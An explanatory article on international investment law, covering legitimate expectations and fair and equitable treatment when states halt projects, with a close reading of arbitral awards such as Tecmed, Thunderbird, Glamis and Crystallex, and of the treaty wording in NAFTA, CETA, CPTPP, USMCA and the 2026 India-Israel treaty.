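# Legitimate expectations and fair and equitable treatment when governments halt investments, from energy projects to AI

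## How a foreign investor can sue a state that stops its project

In international investment law, a legitimate expectation is an expectation that a state created by its own conduct, that an investor reasonably relied on, and that a tribunal or court may protect. It matters most when a government encourages an investment with permits, subsidies, tax breaks or speeches and later stops it. The term "regulatory halt" covers bans (on a kind of mining, for example), moratoria, revoked permits, refusals to renew a license, and pauses ordered while the government works out a policy.

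A state that halts a project may have to compensate the investor even if the halt is lawful under the state's own law. A domestic company can usually seek compensation only in its own country's courts, but a foreign company often has another option, arbitration under an investment treaty. Arbitrators developed much of the law on broken expectations in disputes over landfills, mines, power plants and gambling machines. That law would apply in the same way to a data center, and perhaps to the training of AI models.

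### The treaty, the claimant and the tribunal

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise to treat each other's investors in certain ways. More unusually, it lets investors enforce those promises themselves by suing the host state (the country that receives the investment), without needing their own government to take up the case. States have concluded more than 2,500 of these treaties, according to Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*.

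The claimant has to be foreign, and its home state has to have a treaty in force with the host state. An American developer cannot use a treaty of the United States against the United States. A foreign parent can, however, often claim for what happened to its local subsidiary. In ICSID's *Tecnicas Medioambientales Tecmed S.A. v. The United Mexican States* (2003), which lawyers shorten to *Tecmed*, the claimant was a Madrid company. It owned over 99 percent of one Mexican company, which in turn owned over 99 percent of the company that ran the project. (ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, belongs to the World Bank Group. It administers cases and does not decide them.)

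The claimant also needs an investment that the treaty covers, in the host state's territory. Most treaties define "investment" with a long, open-ended list. Many tribunals also look for a contribution of money or assets, some duration, some risk and, in ICSID cases, a contribution to the host state's economy. A mine or a power plant easily meets these criteria. Lightfoot and colleagues think a data center may meet them too, but a company that serves a country's users from abroad, with no office, staff or equipment there, could be considered only a cross-border service provider.

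The parties form a new tribunal for each case, usually of three arbitrators, rather than going to a permanent court. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the third, who presides, is chosen either by those two, as in *Tecmed*, or by an outside authority. The tribunal takes written pleadings, hears witnesses and issues a binding decision with reasons, called an award. National courts enforce awards under the ICSID Convention or the New York Convention. Earlier awards do not bind later tribunals, but arbitrators cite them constantly, and a single sentence from one award can be quoted in many later ones.

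An investor that wins usually receives money. Arbitrators do not act as a court of appeal over the host state's regulators, and they seldom order a government to reissue a permit, so a state that loses can generally keep its ban and pay compensation.

### Two claims: expropriation and unfair treatment

Investors who challenge a halt tend to claim two breaches together. One is indirect expropriation, in which a state measure leaves the investor with title but destroys substantially all the value or use of the investment. The other is a breach of fair and equitable treatment (FET), the treaty promise to treat foreign investments fairly.

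Expropriation is hard to prove because the loss has to be close to total. The ICSID tribunal in *Tecmed* examined whether the measure had "radically deprived" the investor of the economic use of its assets, and whether the deprivation was permanent. Many halts fall short of this because the company still owns something of value. It may be able to wait out an eighteen-month moratorium, keep running its existing plant after losing permission to expand, or sell the site to someone else. The state can also invoke its police powers, which allow it to regulate in good faith for the public good without paying compensation. The *Tecmed* tribunal accepted that principle as beyond dispute, but it did not accept that an environmental purpose takes a measure outside the treaty, and it weighed the burden on the investor against the public aim.

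FET has no such threshold of loss. Arbitrators look mainly at how the state behaved, and an investor who has lost a third of a project's value can in principle recover that third. Investors therefore rely on FET more often when a halt leaves a project with some value. One drawback is that treaties often leave the phrase undefined. Poon, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Fair and Equitable Treatment*, nonetheless see a general consensus that its core includes protection of legitimate expectations and protection against arbitrary or discriminatory treatment and denial of justice. The scope of protection depends on the treaty's wording, and some treaties limit FET to the minimum standard of treatment, the lowest level that customary international law requires for foreigners.

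### From administrative law to the *Tecmed* landfill

The idea of legitimate expectations came from national administrative law, not from the words "fair and equitable". There, it restrains officials who have told someone how they will act and then do otherwise. In England in the late 1960s, the judge Lord Denning said that a foreigner should get a hearing before his permission to stay was cut short, because he would have a legitimate expectation of staying for the permitted time. German law has a related doctrine, *Vertrauensschutz*, the protection of trust. Arbitrators brought the idea into treaty cases through good faith, a principle that international law already recognized.

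The idea took hold in *Tecmed*. Tecmed bought a hazardous waste landfill near Hermosillo, Mexico, at a public auction in 1996 for about $4 million. The landfill had a federal permit with no end date, and Tecmed asked the regulator, the National Ecology Institute, to put that permit in its subsidiary's name. The Institute sent a letter that appeared to do so, but then asked for the letter back and issued a one-year permit. The next permit was subject to "renewal", while the earlier one had been subject to "extension". An official later testified that this change made refusal easier.

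Meanwhile, residents turned against the site. In 1998 opponents blockaded it for more than a month and held a 192-day sit-in at the town hall. That July the federal, state and city authorities jointly declared that inspections had found no evidence of a health risk. They said the landfill should move anyway, and that the old site would close once the new one was ready. The subsidiary agreed to move and offered to pay much of the cost. In November, before a new site had been settled on, the Institute refused to renew the permit and ordered the landfill to close.

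The ICSID tribunal found both breaches. On expropriation, it reasoned that nobody could use land holding ten years of hazardous waste for anything else. It treated the subsidiary's permit violations as minor, since the authorities had punished them with fines, and it saw no emergency in demonstrations of 200 and 400 people in a city of almost a million. Mexico argued that the holder of a one-year permit could not expect to stay for long. The tribunal disagreed because the permits rested on an environmental declaration that projected a ten-year life for the landfill, so the regulator knew that any buyer would need years to recover its investment. On FET, the tribunal faulted the Institute for not clearly warning the company that it might lose the permit, or giving it a chance to fix the problems.

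Tecmed had claimed $52 million, but the tribunal ordered Mexico to pay about $5.5 million plus interest. The $5.5 million covered the purchase price, later investment and two years of profit. The tribunal allowed only two years because an informed buyer would have assumed that local opposition would force the landfill to move. Tecmed had asked for its permits back only as a fallback, and had called that remedy "absolutely impossible". Once Mexico paid, Tecmed had to hand over the site.

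The passage that later tribunals quoted is much broader than these facts required. The arbitrators wrote that a foreign investor expects the host state to act consistently, "free from ambiguity and totally transparently", so that the investor can know beforehand all the rules that will govern its investment and the policy goals behind them. Hardly any government could meet that standard. The lawyer Zachary Douglas, quoted in Aceris Law's *Legitimate Expectations in Investment Arbitration* (2018), called it "a description of perfect public regulation in a perfect world". His criticism is stronger because he thought the tribunal had been right to hold Mexico liable. A far narrower test would have produced the same result, since three levels of government had said in public that the landfill would operate until its replacement was ready.

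### *Thunderbird* and the four elements

Three years later, an arbitral tribunal under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) adopted a narrower formula in *Thunderbird v. Mexico* (2006), a case that the investor lost. Thunderbird, a Canadian gaming company, claimed at least $100 million. Gambling was illegal in Mexico. In August 2000 Thunderbird's local company asked the interior ministry for an opinion on its "skill machines", which it said involved no chance or betting. The ministry replied that it could not prohibit the machines if they worked as described, and warned that machines governed mainly by luck could fall under the gambling law. About six months later the ministry began to act against the company's gaming halls.

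The arbitrators defined a legitimate expectation, within NAFTA, as a situation in which a state's conduct "creates reasonable and justifiable expectations" on which an investor acts, so that the investor could suffer damage if the state fails to honor them. The definition breaks into four elements:

1. **State conduct.** The host state said or did something on which an investor could build. In *Tecmed* this was the permits and the joint declaration, in *Thunderbird*, the ministry's letter.
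2. **A reasonable expectation.** The investor drew a conclusion from that conduct, and the conclusion was justified. A tribunal in a Bulgarian solar case, as Poon and colleagues report, required both that the investor actually held the expectation and that a normal investor would have held it too.
3. **Reliance.** The investor committed money or took other steps because of what the state had said or done.
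4. **Loss.** The investor suffered damage because the state did not honor the expectation.

Thunderbird could point to state conduct, an official letter addressed to its own company, but it failed on the second element. The machines contained random number generators, operators could adjust the payout rate, players fed in dollar bills, and winning tickets were redeemable for cash. The company had disclosed none of this, so the ministry had based its answer on a description that did not match the machines. The arbitrators also doubted that the company had relied on the letter, because before it arrived the company had leased premises, imported or bought 80 machines and, by its own account, opened for business. They dismissed every claim and ordered Thunderbird to pay about $1.25 million toward Mexico's legal and arbitration costs.

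Some tribunals divide the test differently. The tribunal in *Antaris v. Czech Republic* (2018), which Aceris Law cites, required a clear representation, express or implied, that the state made to induce the investment, then reasonable reliance on it, then repudiation by the state. This test is similar in substance but stricter in requiring an inducement. The four elements do not settle liability by themselves, because most tribunals treat a frustrated expectation as one factor in deciding whether the state breached FET, and the treaty sets how bad the state's conduct must be. The *Thunderbird* arbitrators wrote that only a gross denial of justice or manifest arbitrariness would breach FET under NAFTA.

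### *Bolivia v. Chile* and the doubtful foundation

Tribunals have cited good faith as a basis for protecting expectations that the treaty never mentions. The *Tecmed* tribunal relied on good faith in international law. The *Thunderbird* tribunal cited recent awards and good faith as a principle of customary law, with a footnote to a 1971 book on *Vertrauensschutz* (the protection of trust) between states. Thomas Wälde, the arbitrator Thunderbird had appointed, wrote a separate opinion that examined the doctrine in national and international law much more fully. Opinio Juris' *NAFTA Award in Thunderbird v. Mexico* (2006) singled out his study for praise.

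The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, partly undermined this reasoning in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), usually called *Bolivia v. Chile*. Landlocked Bolivia argued that decades of Chilean statements had obliged Chile to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the Pacific, partly because they had created legitimate expectations. The court noted that arbitrators refer to legitimate expectations when they apply FET clauses in disputes between investors and states. But in a paragraph that Aceris Law reproduces, the court held that this does not mean general international law contains a principle under which such expectations create obligations.

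Treaty tribunals can still rely on legitimate expectations, because their authority comes from the FET clause, and the Court itself linked their awards to that clause. Its judgment also binds only the two states in the case. According to the scholar Michele Potestà, no known tribunal has steadfastly refused to accept that FET covers legitimate expectations, at least in principle.

The judgment does weaken the argument from custom. General international law has older doctrines for holding a state to its word, and the International Court of Justice considered them in the same case. A public declaration binds a state if the state intended to be bound by it. Estoppel stops a party from going back on a statement if the other side relied on it to its own detriment or to the speaker's advantage. Chile had expressed a willingness to talk, for instance "to give an ear to any Bolivian proposal", but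 the judges found no intention to take on a duty. An investor claiming legitimate expectations can rely on a reasonable belief drawn from the state's conduct, which is easier to prove than an intention to be bound. If custom does not supply that easier test, a tribunal has to find it in the meaning of "fair and equitable" and in earlier awards. Many of those awards rely on *Tecmed*, where the arbitrators cited no authority for the broad version.

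This objection helps states most when their treaty ties FET to customary law, as NAFTA did. The tribunal must then show that custom protects expectations at all, which *Bolivia v. Chile* makes harder. A tribunal applying a standalone FET clause can instead say it is interpreting the treaty.

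## How the wording of the treaty changes the protection

When a ministry revokes a company's permit, the company may win compensation under one investment treaty but not under another, even on identical facts. Much depends on the wording of the treaty's fair and equitable treatment (FET) clause. Most clauses require FET without tying it to any other standard. Others tie it to the minimum standard of treatment in customary international law, and many newer treaties define FET, restrict it or omit it.

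The law professor Patrick Dumberry (2023), in *The cost of inaction*, compared 279 awards by the type of clause the arbitrators applied. Tribunals found a breach in 63 of 120 awards under ordinary free-standing clauses, but in only 6 of 27 under NAFTA, which tied FET to the minimum standard. The comparison is rough because the governments and the facts also differed.

### Free-standing clauses

A 2007 treaty between Czechia and Bahrain has a typical free-standing clause, under which investments "shall at all times be accorded fair and equitable treatment". The clause mentions neither customary international law nor expectations. Such clauses make up almost 80 percent of the FET provisions in treaties concluded between 1959 and 2023, according to OECD figures that Dumberry cites.

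Arbitrators have had to decide how much a free-standing fair and equitable treatment (FET) clause requires of states. In *Saluka v. Czechia* (2006), the tribunal reasoned that a state could breach such a clause with "a relatively lower degree of inappropriateness" than the customary minimum standard requires. In Dumberry's survey, 29 of the 120 awards took a position on whether the clause goes further than that standard. Of these, 23 held that it does, and all 23 treated legitimate expectations as part of FET. Most of the remaining tribunals protected expectations without discussing the question.

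The Energy Charter Treaty, a multilateral agreement on energy, gives investors more wording to rely on. The article that promises FET also commits states to create "stable, equitable, favourable and transparent conditions". Tribunals found a breach in 32 of the 54 awards on that article.

Claims under a free-standing clause are still not easy to win. In more than 20 awards from the five years before the survey, tribunals defined expectations narrowly, and they found a breach in only about 30 percent of those awards, which is not far above the NAFTA rate.

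About a tenth of treaties refer to "international law" without mentioning the minimum standard. The treaty between Argentina and the United States, for example, requires FET and adds that treatment may never be "less than that required by international law". Eleven tribunals read international law in such wording as a floor that FET can exceed, and all eleven found a breach. Another eleven thought the wording limited FET to the minimum standard, and of the eight whose results Dumberry could compare, six found no breach. The reading may have decided these cases, but arbitrators who already think a state behaved badly also have a reason to choose the reading that lets them hold it liable.

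### NAFTA and the minimum standard

NAFTA, which bound Canada, Mexico and the United States from 1994 to 2020, used different wording. Article 1105(1), titled "Minimum Standard of Treatment", required "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". Some early tribunals thought the reference to fair and equitable treatment added to the protection under customary international law. The three governments disagreed. In July 2001 their trade ministers, acting as the NAFTA Free Trade Commission, issued *Notes of Interpretation of Certain Chapter 11 Provisions*. The notes state that fair and equitable treatment requires nothing "in addition to or beyond" the customary minimum standard. NAFTA made such interpretations binding on tribunals, and every later tribunal accepted that Article 1105 meant the minimum standard.

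The note did not settle what custom requires. The traditional starting point is *Neer* (1926), a claim over Mexico's investigation of an American's murder. The commissioners looked for conduct amounting to an outrage or bad faith. Investors argued that custom had since evolved. Three awards show how far tribunals took expectations into account.

In *Waste Management v. Mexico* (2004), usually called *Waste Management II*, an American company complained that the city of Acapulco had largely failed to pay for waste services under a fifteen-year concession. The tribunal held that arbitrary, grossly unfair or discriminatory conduct can breach the minimum standard, as can a lack of due process that offends judicial propriety. It also said that a broken representation is relevant to this test if the investor reasonably relied on it. The company lost because Acapulco had failed to pay its debts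 during a financial crisis but had not repudiated the whole deal, and because the company could pursue the debt in other forums.

The test was stricter in *Glamis Gold v. United States* (2009). Glamis, a Canadian company, planned an open-pit gold mine in the California desert, near land sacred to the Quechan tribe. The federal government rejected the plan in 2001 but later withdrew the rejection. California then required companies to refill such pits, which Glamis said made the mine uneconomic. The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim because the project was still worth more than $20 million. For a breach of FET, it required egregious and shocking conduct, judged by today's standards rather than those of 1926. It would consider disappointed expectations only if the state had deliberately induced the investment and its relationship with the investor was at least close to a contract. Glamis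 had relied on existing law and how officials had applied it, but nobody had promised that the rules would stay the same.

*Mobil v. Canada* (2012) concerned two oil projects off Newfoundland. The companies already had to support local research and training under approved plans, which set out more principles than figures. In 2004 the offshore regulator set minimum spending levels. The tribunal unanimously found no breach of NAFTA's Article 1105. According to ABlawg's *From Regulatory Chill to Regulatory Concussion*, the award means that an investor cannot complain of regulatory change without proving that the government promised to keep the existing regime. The companies still won, because a majority found that the spending rules breached a separate NAFTA article that bars requirements to buy local goods and services.

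Under all three awards, an investor whose only complaint is that the law changed will lose. A promise helps the investor show that the change was arbitrary or grossly unfair, and most NAFTA tribunals have treated expectations as a "factor" in applying other parts of the standard. The treaty's wording matters most when a government breaks a written promise after a hearing and for reasons it honestly holds. A tribunal applying a free-standing clause could find that the broken promise is itself a breach, but a NAFTA tribunal would need to find more than that, such as arbitrary or grossly unfair conduct.

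A state can still lose under the higher threshold. Dumberry found ten awards under other treaties whose clauses resemble the post-NAFTA American model. The tribunals applied the minimum standard in all ten, and most still found a breach.

### Does custom protect expectations at all?

Lawyers who act for investors argue that fair treatment includes respecting an investor's expectations. In their view, a government that attracts a company's money with an assurance and then breaks that assurance has treated the company unfairly in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever standard the treaty names. Gornitzky's *The New India-Israel Bilateral Investment Treaty Enters into Force* (2026), a client note from an Israeli law firm, makes a cautious version of this argument about a 1996 treaty. It says that the treaty's general fair and equitable treatment clause "arguably" obliged the state to respect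 legitimate expectations.

The United States, Canada and Mexico have argued before NAFTA tribunals that customary international law does not oblige states to protect investors' legitimate expectations. A customary rule needs a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and these governments say no one has shown a practice of compensating foreigners for disappointed expectations. They also say the investor must prove that the rule exists, a position recorded in the OECD's *Designs of “fair and equitable treatment” provisions in recent investment treaties* (2025).

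When a treaty ties fair and equitable treatment to customary international law, states have the better case that investors' expectations are not protected in their own right. *Bolivia v. Chile* supports them, and the *Glamis* tribunal pointed out that arbitrators' awards are not state practice. Most NAFTA tribunals have not had to decide the question, because a broken promise needs no separate customary rule if it is only evidence of arbitrary conduct.

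### CETA: a promise that the tribunal may consider

Newer treaties try to settle the matter in the text. The Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement between the European Union and Canada (CETA) replaces the open phrase with a list. Under Article 8.10, in Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, a state breaches FET through:

- denial of justice
- a fundamental breach of due process
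- manifest arbitrariness
- targeted discrimination on manifestly wrongful grounds
- abusive treatment such as coercion
- any further element that the parties agree to add

The list does not include frustrated expectations, so a broken promise is not a separate breach. But under Article 8.10(4), the tribunal "may take into account" a specific representation that the state made to induce the investment. The representation must have created a legitimate expectation, the investor must have relied on it in deciding to make or keep the investment, and the state must then have frustrated it. The word "may" lets the tribunal decide how much weight to give these facts. A broken promise could help to show that a revocation was manifestly arbitrary.

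Article 8.9(2) limits claims further. The "mere fact" that a state regulates in a way that interferes with an investor's expectations, including expected profits, is not a breach. A state is therefore liable for a general change in the law only if there is some additional fault.

In 2022 the EU and Canada drafted an interpretation that would tighten the test again. Under the *Draft Decision and Declarations CETA* (2022), only "written, specific and unambiguous representations" from the competent authority would count, so a minister's spoken encouragement would not. Tribunals would also have to consider whether a prudent and informed investor could have formed the expectation. Under another passage, quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Is the CETA Joint Committee About to Issue Its First Joint Interpretation* (2022), a "merely inconsistent or questionable application of a policy or procedure"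 is not manifestly arbitrary. A state could use that passage to argue that reversing an earlier position is merely inconsistent.

The campaign group Transport & Environment argues that CETA extends investor protection by writing expectations into the treaty. The text does help investors in one way, because a state can no longer argue that expectations are irrelevant. But the group also says that frustrating those expectations breaches the article, and Article 8.10(4) does not make it a breach. Tribunals have not had much chance to settle the point. Article 8.10 was excluded when CETA began to apply provisionally in 2017, pending ratification by every EU member state, and Dumberry knew of no award on any closed-list clause in 2023.

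### CPTPP and USMCA: a frustrated expectation is not enough

The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia and Canada, ties FET to customary international law, much as NAFTA did. Article 9.6(4), as published in *Investment* by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), adds that the "mere fact" that a state acts in a way that "may be inconsistent with an investor's expectations" is not a breach, even if the investor suffers a loss. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020, has the same sentence in Article 14.6(4). The OECD traces this type of wording to a 2016 revision of the treaty between Australia and Singapore.

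Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The USMCA/CUSMA/T-MEC's Entry Into Force* (2020) interprets the provision to mean that FET generally does not cover breaches of an investor's expectations. This goes slightly further than the text, because the word "mere" excludes only claims that rest on the expectation alone. An investor can still bring a claim that combines a broken assurance with discrimination, bad faith or an unfair procedure. On this reading, the provision mostly confirms the approach in *Waste Management II*.

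Investors can also try to use the sentence against states that signed older treaties without it, arguing that if states had to exclude expectations expressly, FET must have covered them before. States can answer that both provisions open with "for greater certainty", which presents the sentence as a clarification of the existing rule.

A more serious limit in USMCA is that most investors cannot enforce its FET promise themselves. Annex 14-D, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, allows arbitration only between an American investor and Mexico, or a Mexican investor and the United States. These investors can bring claims for discrimination or direct expropriation, but not for unfair treatment or indirect expropriation. A separate annex gives wider rights to some investors with government contracts in sectors such as energy and telecommunications.

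### Subsidies

A government may leave a project's permit in place but cut the subsidy that made the project profitable. Several newer treaties address such cuts directly, including CETA and CPTPP, which do so in different ways.

Under CETA's Article 8.9(3), a decision not to issue, renew or maintain a subsidy is not a breach if the state made no "specific commitment under law or contract" to provide it, or if the state followed the subsidy's own terms. A state that signed a contract for ten years of payments therefore can't use this rule to defend cutting them, unless the contract allowed the cut. The state and the investor could still dispute whether a statute that fixes a payment for a set period is a specific commitment "under law". If a competent court or authority orders a state to stop a subsidy or ask for it back, Article 8.9(4) lets the state do so without compensating the investor.

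Under CPTPP Article 9.6(5), a state does not breach FET merely by withholding, changing or reducing a subsidy, even one it had promised. The company with the ten-year contract would have to show something more, such as a cut aimed only at foreigners. Its contract matters more in an expropriation claim, where Article 9.8(6) protects the state only if it made no specific commitment or kept to the subsidy's terms. USMCA Article 14.6 has no paragraph on subsidies, so its general sentence on expectations applies to them.

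### India and Israel: a treaty without FET

India and Israel have gone further and dropped the phrase "fair and equitable treatment" from their new investment treaty, which entered into force on July 4, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026), Article 5.1 prohibits denial of justice, fundamental breaches of due process, targeted and unjustified discrimination, and manifestly abusive or manifestly arbitrary treatment. The list resembles CETA's. An investor whose host state broke an assurance would have to present the breach as evidence of manifestly arbitrary treatment.

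The previous treaty, from 1996, had a general FET clause. India ended that treaty in 2017, after several costly arbitrations, though its terms seemed to keep protecting investments that already existed. Gornitzky thinks the new treaty has ended that protection too. If so, an Israeli company that built a plant in India in 2010 lost its FET protection this summer. The new treaty also lacks a most-favored-nation clause, a provision investors have used to claim better terms from a host state's other treaties.

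The India-Israel treaty does not cover subsidies, taxation or local government measures, so an investor has no claim under it if a city, rather than a ministry, revokes the permit. In other cases the investor must normally spend three years in the local courts before it can begin the steps toward arbitration. Mutual investment was only about $360 million in 2024, according to S. Horowitz's *Israel-India Bilateral Investment Agreement Enters Into Force*, so the treaty matters mainly as a guide to what India may offer other countries. India's finance ministry, quoted in IANS's *Landmark India-Israel bilateral investment pact comes into force* (2026), called it robust in protecting investors while "flexible enough to retain sovereign policy space".

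### Exceptions for the environment, health and security

A treaty exception may permit a halt that would otherwise breach the treaty, but some provisions that look like exceptions give the state very little protection. USMCA's Article 14.16 allows environmental, health and safety measures that are "otherwise consistent with this Chapter", so it does not excuse a measure that breaches FET. CETA's Article 8.4 allows a "moratorium or ban" that protects natural resources, but only as an exception to the rules on market access, not to the FET obligation.

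Other treaties have real exceptions, often modeled on world trade law, for measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. The state usually has to show that the measure was necessary and was not applied arbitrarily. Even then it may have to pay, since the majority in *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021) held that an environmental exception did not remove the duty to compensate. India and Colombia addressed compensation in a 2018 declaration, quoted by the OECD, which states that FET "does not require compensation" for measures that further public policy objectives, including protecting the environment and health.

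Security exceptions can be broader still. The 1996 treaty between India and Israel had an exception for action to protect essential security interests, and a tribunal could review whether the action met its terms. The exception in the 2026 treaty covers measures that the state itself "considers necessary", and an annex bars tribunals from reviewing the state's decision to invoke it. A government that halts a project on security grounds, including a technology project, may therefore have a complete defense.

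### One revoked permit under six clauses

Suppose a national environment ministry tells a foreign company in a signed letter that it may run a new waste plant for ten years if it meets certain conditions. The company builds the plant and meets the conditions. Three years later, a new minister who opposes such plants gives the company a hearing, publishes reasons and revokes the permit. The ministry also ends the company's subsidy, which came from a general program with no fixed term. The site keeps half its value, so an expropriation claim would probably fail, and no exception applies. The table gives the likely results of an FET claim or its nearest equivalent.

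| Clause | The revoked permit | The ended subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-standing FET | Probably a breach: the company relied on a written promise made to it | A weak claim without a promise of duration |
| NAFTA Article 1105 with the 2001 note | Uncertain: the letter counts, but the company must show gross unfairness or arbitrariness | Almost certainly no breach |
| CETA Articles 8.9 and 8.10 | Uncertain: the tribunal may consider the letter, but must find manifest arbitrariness or another listed breach | No breach, because the state made no specific commitment |
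| CPTPP Article 9.6 | Probably no breach, unless the company proves more than a frustrated expectation | Not a breach by itself |
| USMCA Article 14.6 | The same test as CPTPP, but the company cannot bring the claim unless it holds a qualifying government contract | The same obstacle |
| India-Israel Article 5.1 | Probably no breach, given the hearing and the reasons; local courts come first | Outside the treaty |

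## Which promises, permits and words of encouragement count

A signed letter promising a named company ten years of operation is about the strongest assurance an investor can have without a contract. Most investors who sue over a halt have something weaker, such as a license with conditions, a minister's interview or a mayor's praise for the project. Arbitrators have never adopted an official ranking of assurances, but they rank them fairly consistently in their awards.

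*Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008) comes closest to stating that order explicitly. An American insurer owned an Argentine company that kept its reserves in bank deposits and government debt. In the financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze deposits, ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and defaulted, although its leaders had insisted that the link and the deposits were safe. The tribunal held that political statements have the least legal value. General laws create only "reduced expectations" (quoted in Bianchi, 2022, *The Role of Investor-State Tribunals in Determining the Scope and Content*), while contractual undertakings deserve more protection when a government changes them on its own. The insurer recovered only $2.8 million, for treasury bills that the government had replaced on poor terms after the worst of the crisis. That result fits the ranking, though the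 treaty's exception for emergencies explains much of it.

The table applies the same approach to projects that a government later halts.

| What the state gave | Who must have given it | What it can protect |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization clause or other contract | A body with the legal power to make that promise | The terms agreed, including unchanged law if the contract covers it |
| Written assurance to a named project | The authority that controls the decision | The result or next step that the authority described |
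| Permit or concession | The licensing authority, within its powers | The permitted activity, subject to the permit's conditions and the governing law |
| Official encouragement | Ideally the authority that will decide | Seldom a particular result, sometimes a fair procedure |
| Political speech | Even a head of government may not be enough | Very little as a promise, though it can help to prove a motive |

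### Contracts and stabilization clauses

A stabilization clause gives the strongest protection because it directly addresses the risk that the law will change. In *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007), the tribunal affirmed a state's right to enact, modify or cancel a law, but recognized an exception for "an agreement, in the form of a stabilisation clause or otherwise" (quoted in Bianchi).

Parkerings, a Norwegian parking company, had a contract but no such clause. In 1999 its Lithuanian subsidiary agreed with the city of Vilnius to run street parking and build multi-story car parks. New national rules then disrupted the arrangement, and the city terminated the contract in 2004. The tribunal was willing to consider implied as well as express assurances, but found that Lithuania had given neither. It also thought that a company investing in a country moving from Soviet rule to European Union membership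 should have expected the law to change. It dismissed all the claims.

Whether a promise counts depends partly on who signed it. A city can promise to pay a contractor or keep a street available, but it normally can't promise that the national parliament won't change parking law. An investor who wants that protection needs a commitment from a body with the power to give it.

A contract also protects only what it grants. Crystallex, a Canadian mining company, had a contract with a Venezuelan state corporation to develop the Las Cristinas gold deposit. The contract ran for twenty years and could be extended to forty (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Crystallex International Corporation v. Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela*, 2017). Crystallex still needed several permits before it could start, so the arbitrators refused to treat the contract as a promise of twenty years of mining.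 The company itself acknowledged that its expectation depended on meeting the legal requirements.

An investor may recover little money even when a government breaks an agreement. Vulcan Materials, an American quarrying company, based its NAFTA claim against Mexico partly on a 1986 investment agreement, according to a pleading published by Transnational Dispute Management. It sought more than $1.7 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Mexico to pay Vulcan Materials less than 1% of arbitration claim*. In a statement carried in Mexico Solidarity's *Arbitral Tribunal Dismisses Almost All of Vulcan's Claims Against Mexico*, Vulcan says the tribunal found that Mexico had failed to honor an agreement to release some of the company's stone reserves. But the tribunal awarded only about $15.8 million, for the closure of one operation. It awarded no damages for other breaches, according to Mealey's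 *Split Tribunal Awards Mining Company $15.8M In NAFTA Claim Against Mexico* (2026).

### The letter in *Crystallex*

In *Crystallex v. Venezuela* (2016), the ICSID tribunal looked for a promise of a substantive benefit, made to the individual investor and "precise as to its content and clear as to its form". It rejected seven of the eight expectations the company listed and accepted the one based on a letter.

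Some of the claimed expectations were circular, since expecting reasonable treatment adds nothing to a claim for fair treatment. Others amounted to expecting Venezuela to follow its own laws, which the tribunal thought insufficient without a specific promise, arbitrary or opaque conduct, or an abuse of power. Laws usually leave officials some discretion, so meeting the technical requirements does not guarantee a permit.

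The remaining assurances were too vague or came from people who could not grant the environmental permit. In June 2005 the Ministry of Mines said that the permit was "well on track", but the ministry did not control the permit and had not yet approved the project's feasibility study. A year later the mayor and the head of the National Assembly's mining commission declared their support, though neither could decide the application. In October 2007 an official from the environment ministry, which was responsible for the permit, attended an Assembly meeting about the project but spoke only in general terms.

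In the letter of May 16, 2007, by contrast, the environment ministry's permitting office wrote that it had "analyzed and approved" the project's environmental measures. It said the permit "will be handed over" once Crystallex had posted a bond and the office had checked it. The arbitrators noted that the ministry had used the future tense to express a fact, not a possibility. On the same day, the ministry asked for taxes that by law were due only when it issued the permit.

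Venezuela reasonably objected that the letter was a request for a bond, and that Crystallex had itself told shareholders in 2007 that it could not be sure when, or whether, the permit would come. The tribunal saw some force in the argument that the letter was not a formal approval. The ministry's 1996 approval for an earlier developer of the site had been much more detailed. But the tribunal held that the ministry could not disown such explicit statements merely because of the kind of document they appeared in.

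The letter also referred to gold "exploration", which would have been useless to a company that wanted to open a mine. The arbitrators read it as a mistake for "exploitation", meaning extraction. The exploration stage was already over, and other official documents, including the ministry's later refusal, referred to extraction.

That refusal came eleven months after the letter and ran to two and a half pages. The ministry cited global warming, a concern it had never raised in four years of review, and relied on studies it neither named nor attached. The tribunal accepted that Venezuela was entitled to worry about the environment and said it would not second-guess the substance of a technical decision. It found a breach because the ministry had reversed itself without a transparent or reasoned explanation. The state corporation later ended the mining contract too.

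The award is less clear about what the letter promised. At one point the arbitrators described a legitimate expectation that Crystallex would get the permit promptly after paying the bond and taxes, but in their conclusion they described an expectation that the permitting procedure would go ahead. They also said that a state is always free to refuse a permit affecting its natural resources, provided it treats the applicant fairly. The second, narrower expectation fits that statement better, and it makes the letter an assurance about how the state would finish the process rather than an unconditional right to a mine.

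The tribunal valued Crystallex's loss at $1.202 billion, and interest brought the total to $1.386 billion, according to the company's announcement in Business Wire, *Crystallex awarded US$1.386 billion by ICSID for expropriation of Las Cristinas*. That sum can't be attributed to the letter alone, because the tribunal also found that Venezuela had unlawfully expropriated the project.

### *Metalclad* and assurances about another authority's permit

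An assurance is harder to assess when one level of government gives it about a permit that another level controls. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), the American waste company Metalclad had bought a business with federal permits to build and operate a hazardous waste landfill in Guadalcázar, San Luis Potosí. Federal officials told Metalclad that it had the approvals it needed. When the municipality objected that the company lacked a local building permit, the officials advised it to apply for one and said the municipality had no basis to refuse.

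Metalclad finished the landfill, but protests kept it from opening. The municipality refused the permit in December 1995, thirteen months after the application, at a meeting it had not invited the company to. In 1997 the state governor declared the area a reserve for a rare cactus. The NAFTA tribunal held that Metalclad had been entitled to rely on the federal officials. It found both unfair treatment and expropriation, and awarded about $16.7 million.

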